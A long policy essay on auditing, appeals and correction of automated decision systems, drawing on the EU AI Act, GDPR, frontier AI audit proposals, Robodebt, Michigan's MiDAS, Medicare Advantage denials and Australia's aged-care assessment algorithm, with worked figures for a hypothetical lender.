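The EU's AI Act relies less on private auditors. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies, independent organisations that EU countries designate to check high-risk systems before they go on the market. But under Article 43, most Annex III systems don't need one. The provider of a credit scoring system, for example, checks its own compliance. Notified bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification.

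Outside scrutiny therefore depends largely on the authorities that supervise the market afterwards. For a bank, this is normally the financial supervisor. Article 74 gives these authorities full access, remotely if appropriate, to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have already proved insufficient.

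This order makes sense for a lender like the one here. An authority can find faulty data or a gap between groups without the source code, so reading the code first would waste its staff's time. The order suits neural networks less well, because their source code mostly describes how to train and run them, while what they have learned is in the weights. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An authority could argue that the weights fall under the documentation or the code, but a provider could dispute this.

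The effect of these powers also depends on how often authorities ask for data and how thoroughly they test it. There is no record of either yet, because companies don't have to meet the duties for credit scoring until December 2027.

### Auditing the companies behind the models

A lender that rents a language model can't give its auditor access it doesn't have, so someone has to audit the developer too. Proposals for this have multiplied in 2026.

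In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues propose that outside auditors use confidential company information to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. Their four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers judge how much to rely on an audit, since "independent experts tested the model" could mean a week of queries or a year inside the company.

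In September Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator can see tests the company chose not to publish and ask the staff why. But she may come to depend on the company's goodwill, particularly if it can end the arrangement at any time.

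On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The six companies have accepted the principle of outside audits, but a company that ignored an auditor's findings would face public criticism at most.

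Two Californian bills from 2025 address who may audit. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims. This would have given developers a strong reason to be audited, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

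### Who pays the auditor

The same problem arises whenever a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Local Law 144 bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still hires the auditor, as *Auditing Work* (2024) describes. An auditor who reports bad ratios might not be hired again the next year.

There is good evidence that this matters, although it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who typically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.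 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

A regulator could do much the same with lenders by collecting a fee from each, assigning the auditors and rechecking some of the files they reviewed. The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much random assignment alone achieved. AI audits also require more judgement than measuring smoke, which may make them harder to recheck. But the lender's data are easy to recheck. If the first auditor had ignored all 32 or so errors in her 2,000 files, a second auditor who reopened 200 of the files at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

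### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an auditor could leak their models or methods. Casper and colleagues respond with safeguards that other industries already use. An auditor can run tests on the company's servers through an interface that doesn't let her copy the model, or she can work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities in this way. Contracts and professional rules can include penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be a bigger risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

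This reply is convincing for a lender, whose formula would be worth little to a thief, but less complete for the most advanced models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct a model, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both fully secure and flexible enough for every test. This risk is a reason to restrict who may see the weights, but it hardly explains why a company would withhold its test results or its list of complaints from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

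### Do audits only lend approval?

The most serious criticism of audits is that they reassure people without changing anything, which critics of AI audits call "audit washing". Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, a company that expects an audit will produce whatever auditors can count, such as signatures, policies and training hours, whether or not its decisions improve.

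Local Law 144 gives the charge some support. Gerchick and colleagues note that news outlets first described the law as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of bias, although it only required them to publish some ratios. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 on the wrong measure could call its software "independently audited", and few candidates would know what to ask about the audit.

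Some audits have also embarrassed the organisation under audit. ProPublica could examine COMPAS without an invitation because it had access to public records. The Comptroller found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. Even the weak reports under Local Law 144 contained enough figures for Gerchick and colleagues to show what was missing. None of these auditors depended on the audited organisation for payment, and all of them published their findings.

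Whether an audit gives unearned approval thus depends largely on what its readers can check. Casper and colleagues want every report to state the auditor's access and methods. A report on the lender should also state the sample size, the standard applied, who chose the files and which errors remain uncorrected. If the lender publishes only a seal of approval, applicants can't tell whether the auditor examined 30 cases per group or 1,000, or whether anyone has reopened the refusals she found to be wrong.

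## Appeals, correction and the power to stop a system

The lender refused an applicant on 3 March 2026 over a loan she had already repaid. She sent proof eight days later, but nobody reopened her case. An auditor who samples 2,000 of the year's refusals will probably never see her file, so her best chance is an appeal. An appeal could also help people with the same problem who never complain, but only if the lender does more than correct her record.

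### From one complaint to a changed system

A complaint like hers can lead to six steps:

1. She contests the refusal by telling the lender that the debt ratio of 40% is wrong and enclosing the bank's letter.
2. An officer who did not handle the refusal reviews the case afresh, and reads the letter and the register extract before she looks at the old score.
3. The lender reverses the decision, because the correct ratio of 30% gives a score of 410. It also asks the register to delete the loan so that other lenders don't refuse her.
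4. Staff search the records for other refusals that relied on repaid loans in the same register.
5. The lender repairs the cause, for example by rejecting register extracts more than 30 days old.
6. If the repair takes time, the lender suspends refusals that depend on this register.

If a system has a serious fault, the organisation should suspend it first. A complaints clerk can usually handle a challenge to a decision, review the decision and reverse it without help. Searching for other affected cases, repairing the system and suspending it require access to many files and authority over the system, so an organisation can answer complaints for years without fixing their cause.

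### What the law requires

When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person affected the right to contest the decision and have a human review it. If a statute permits the automation instead, the statute must provide its own safeguards. The company normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about the request. Data protection authorities advise in their guidelines that the reviewer should consider any new information the person provides, so merely rerunning the formula on the old data would not be enough.

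Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data corrected. If the register corrects its entry, Article 19 normally requires it to tell the organisations that received the old one. The lender could then update the applicant's file but leave the refusal in place, because neither article requires it to reconsider the application.

In Britain, people generally have the right to human intervention in significant decisions that are solely automated, and to contest the result, even when the decision doesn't rest on a contract or consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also requires organisations to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and deal with them "without undue delay".

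The EU's AI Act focuses more on systems than on individual decisions. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing ones or disables it. A lender already using the system would therefore have to stop after a recall, but not after a withdrawal. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the provider and the authority. For Annex III systems, both duties start in December 2027.

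Under Article 79, if authorities find that a system presents such a risk and breaks the Act, they can also order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, they can prohibit or restrict the system themselves. Article 85 lets anyone report a suspected breach. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can also ban a company from processing data in a particular way.

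None of these provisions clearly requires a search for similar cases. A lender could replace a faulty system with a better one and leave everyone it had wrongly refused without a loan. The best argument for a duty to search is the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data. Once the lender knows that a register lists repaid loans, checking other refusals that relied on it seems a reasonable step, but a company could dispute this.

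### Why a reversal rate misleads

After the officers' ten-minute reviews, 1,260 wrong refusals and 27,636 correct ones still stand. Suppose 5% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 1% of the correctly refused. The lender then receives 63 justified appeals and 276 unjustified ones. If 80% of the justified appeals and none of the unjustified ones succeed, about 50 of the 339 appeals succeed, or 15%.

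A manager would be mistaken to present this as proof that the lender is right 85% of the time, and so would a critic who claimed that 15% of its refusals are wrong. Of the refusals that stand, 4.4% are wrong. Neither the 85% nor the 15% figure shows that about 1,210 wrong refusals, or 96% of all wrong refusals, are never corrected.

If w is the share of standing refusals that are wrong, a the share of those that people appeal, b the share of right refusals that people appeal, and s the share of justified appeals that succeed, then

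share of appeals that succeed = (s × a × w) / (a × w + b × (1 − w))

Only w measures how often the lender is wrong. The lender can change the result considerably by making appeals easier or harder, without improving any decisions. In the table, the easy appeal is a button in the refusal email, and the hard one requires certified copies of documents.

| | Easy appeals | Present process | Hard appeals |
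|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals appealed | 252 (20%) | 63 (5%) | 13 (1%) |
| Right refusals appealed | 2,764 (10%) | 276 (1%) | 28 (0.1%) |
| Successful appeals | 202 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | About 7% | About 15% | About 25% |
| Wrong refusals never corrected | 1,058 | 1,210 | 1,250 |

The easy appeals process helps twenty times as many people as the hard one but has a lower success rate. A regulator who took a low reversal rate as a sign of good decisions would misjudge both processes.

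The overall appeal rate doesn't show which applicants get wrong refusals corrected. Suppose half the wrongly refused applicants are used to dealing with officials and 9% of them appeal, while only 1% of the other half do. The overall rate is 5%, but about 45 of every 50 corrections go to the first half.

### Denials by American health insurers

American health insurance provides some of the best figures on real appeals. Medicare is the public programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, and private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans within it. These insurers often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, the insurers decided about 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and denied 4.1 million wholly or partly. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned about 81% of the appealed denials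 at least in part.

That amounts to roughly 470,000 appeals, 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. The unchallenged denials were probably right more often than the appealed ones, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case. Some reversals happen because a doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time, so the original denial may have been reasonable.

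A random sample avoids the first problem. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 denied requests from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the share was the same in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year. This is a rough guess because the sample is small and old, but for estimating how often an ordinary denial is wrong, 13% is a far better starting point than 81%.

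Other programmes have very different rates. KFF found that people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed their decisions in 44% of those appeals. The rules and the people who appeal differ between the programmes, so the difference in rates is not evidence that these insurers decide more carefully than Medicare Advantage plans. Both sets of figures include decisions by staff as well as by software.

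### Robodebt

Correcting individual decisions can help keep a bad rule in use. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the income people had reported while on benefits with yearly totals from the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips, the software divided the yearly total by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

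For example, a student might earn 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and claim a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she claims. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, at 500 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid 200 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a bill for 2,600 dollars that she doesn't owe.

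Her entitlement depended on what she had actually earned in each fortnight, so the software correctly applied an unlawful rule. As IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* recounts, a Royal Commission found in 2023 that the scheme's reliance on income averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began.

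People who complained could often get a debt reduced or cancelled if they found payslips from years earlier. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to rule that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. The government didn't appeal them, but it kept averaging other people's income. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, so the court no longer had a reason to rule.

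In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that the averaging had no proper legal basis. That November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone and conceded, in another court case, that the debt of the applicant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund 721 million dollars. The complaints process had been correcting debts for years, but nobody with authority over the scheme treated a cancelled debt as evidence that other debts produced by the same rule could also be wrong.

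### MiDAS

Many people accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan didn't know there was a decision to appeal. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched claims for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used because her benefits had ended. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from her wages or tax refund. Some people first learned of the finding when the agency took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

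Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic fraud findings later that year. Robert Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), gives the results of the state's later review:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't prove that their involvement halved the error rate. The agency still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people in cases that involved staff. The review found this many mistakes because it included people who had never appealed. In 2022, seven years after the automatic findings ended, Michigan agreed to pay 20 million US dollars to settle a class action.

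### Australia's aged-care assessments

Australia's government pays for older people's care at home through a programme called Support at Home. A trained assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and two algorithms then set the level of funding and the person's priority. The tool became mandatory in November 2025. It is fairly simple technology, which ANAO, the national audit office, describes as a rules-based algorithm. Assessors may not change the result, even if they think it is clinically wrong.

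According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the algorithm places people in one of eight funding levels, which range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. Being placed one level too low can cost someone between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars. The tool combines 11 separately validated tests, but there is no public evidence that the combination predicts what care people need. Experts instead estimated the appropriate support from people's answers.

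iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that by July 2026 a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review. Some people had asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, and the tool gave them a lower level of support. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept to that pace, the 834 requests came from under 1% of the people assessed. For the same reasons as at the lender, this low share is very weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

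Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These show that the fault is real, but not how common it is. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An appeal that succeeds near the end of such a wait may come too late to help much.

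The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the system on 26 October 2026. He found that the health department had administered it unreasonably and made too little use of complaints to detect faults. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department cited 22,000 trials in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

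Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the ombudsman concluded health officials had not understood important parts of the rules they had drawn up, and perhaps still didn't. The department had also not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Yet it blamed assessors when the tool gave inappropriate results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It is fair to expect assessors to enter accurate answers, but not to hold them responsible for a result they have no power to change.

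The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably. This is a serious argument, because assessors who can override a result may do so more readily for people who argue well or have persistent relatives. But the department could guard against this by requiring written reasons for each override and comparing override rates between assessors and between groups of patients. If many overrides concerned motor neurone disease, for example, that would suggest a fault in how the algorithm treats the disease, and the department could correct it for everyone affected, including people whose assessors had not objected.

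The Senate passed a bill to restore this power on 2 July 2026. The Greens sponsored it with the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the governing Labor party opposed the bill and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism. Assessors can refer difficult cases to the department under this approach, but the Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. He wanted the officials who make the formal decisions to be able to replace an inappropriate result themselves. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithms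 to report in the first half of that year.

The bill had apparently still not become law in late November, and the tool is still making decisions. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported on 29 November that a Senate committee's interim report had called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm.

Stopping all assessments would also cause harm. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. If assessors had the power to override results, they could set aside a bad one while the service continued.

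### The missing federal framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission had proposed general rules for cases like this. IDM's *Government Pledge to Demystify Automated Decision-Making* lists a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with the recommendations on these points. The department had published information about its funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

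On 20 July 2026 the Australian government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The Russian article *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) notes that the government had not decided which systems to include, whether to cover contractors, what explanations people should get, how appeals would work or who would supervise compliance. By 5 November it had not set a date for a draft, although public consultation had ended in January 2025, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức TTXVN.

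Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain the grounds and guarantee a right to review. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, also wants compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent watchdog with powers to investigate.

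The government has proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. iTnews reported in July that a bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. The former Human Rights Commissioner Ed Santow objected that automated decisions under the scheme would become harder to review. Giving software more discretion before settling how people can appeal repeats the sequence in Robodebt, where the means of correcting the scheme came years after the debts.

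### Who should look for the mistakes

An appeal puts much of the work on the person the mistake has already harmed. If each appeal takes the lender two hours and the applicant five, the 339 appeals take the lender 678 hours and the applicants nearly 1,700. The lender then spends more than 13 hours of staff time for each of the 50 corrections.

The lender could spend about the same time looking for mistakes itself. A careful checker who spent 20 minutes on each of 2,000 randomly sampled standing refusals would find about 87 wrong ones in 667 hours. None of those applicants would have to write a letter. The lender would also get an estimate of its overall error rate, which appeals can't provide.

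The larger benefit comes from using the sample to find similar cases. Suppose 52 of the 87 mistakes involve repaid loans in one register. This suggests that about 750 of the 1,260 wrong refusals have the same cause. If the lender's records show which 3,000 refusals depended on that register, staff could check them all in 1,000 hours and correct most of the 750, which is less than an hour and a half per correction.

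But sampling can't replace appeals. A checker who compares files with their sources may never learn that a gap in someone's employment was parental leave, because only the applicant knows. The checker may also share the organisation's assumptions. One who confirmed that Robodebt used the correct yearly incomes and divided them by 26 would have approved every debt. Someone who says "I earned nothing in those months" challenges the rule itself, and staff have to pass that objection to a person who can change the rule.

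The lender should therefore set triggers before anything goes wrong. Three successful appeals with the same cause in one month could start a search for similar cases, and an error rate above 3% in the monthly sample could stop each refusal letter from going out until someone has checked it. With 4.4% of its standing refusals wrong, the lender would already have exceeded that limit. The power to stop the letters should belong to someone other than the head of credit, who set the threshold and has her own results to defend. Approvals can continue in the meantime, as a welfare agency can suspend debt collection without suspending benefits.
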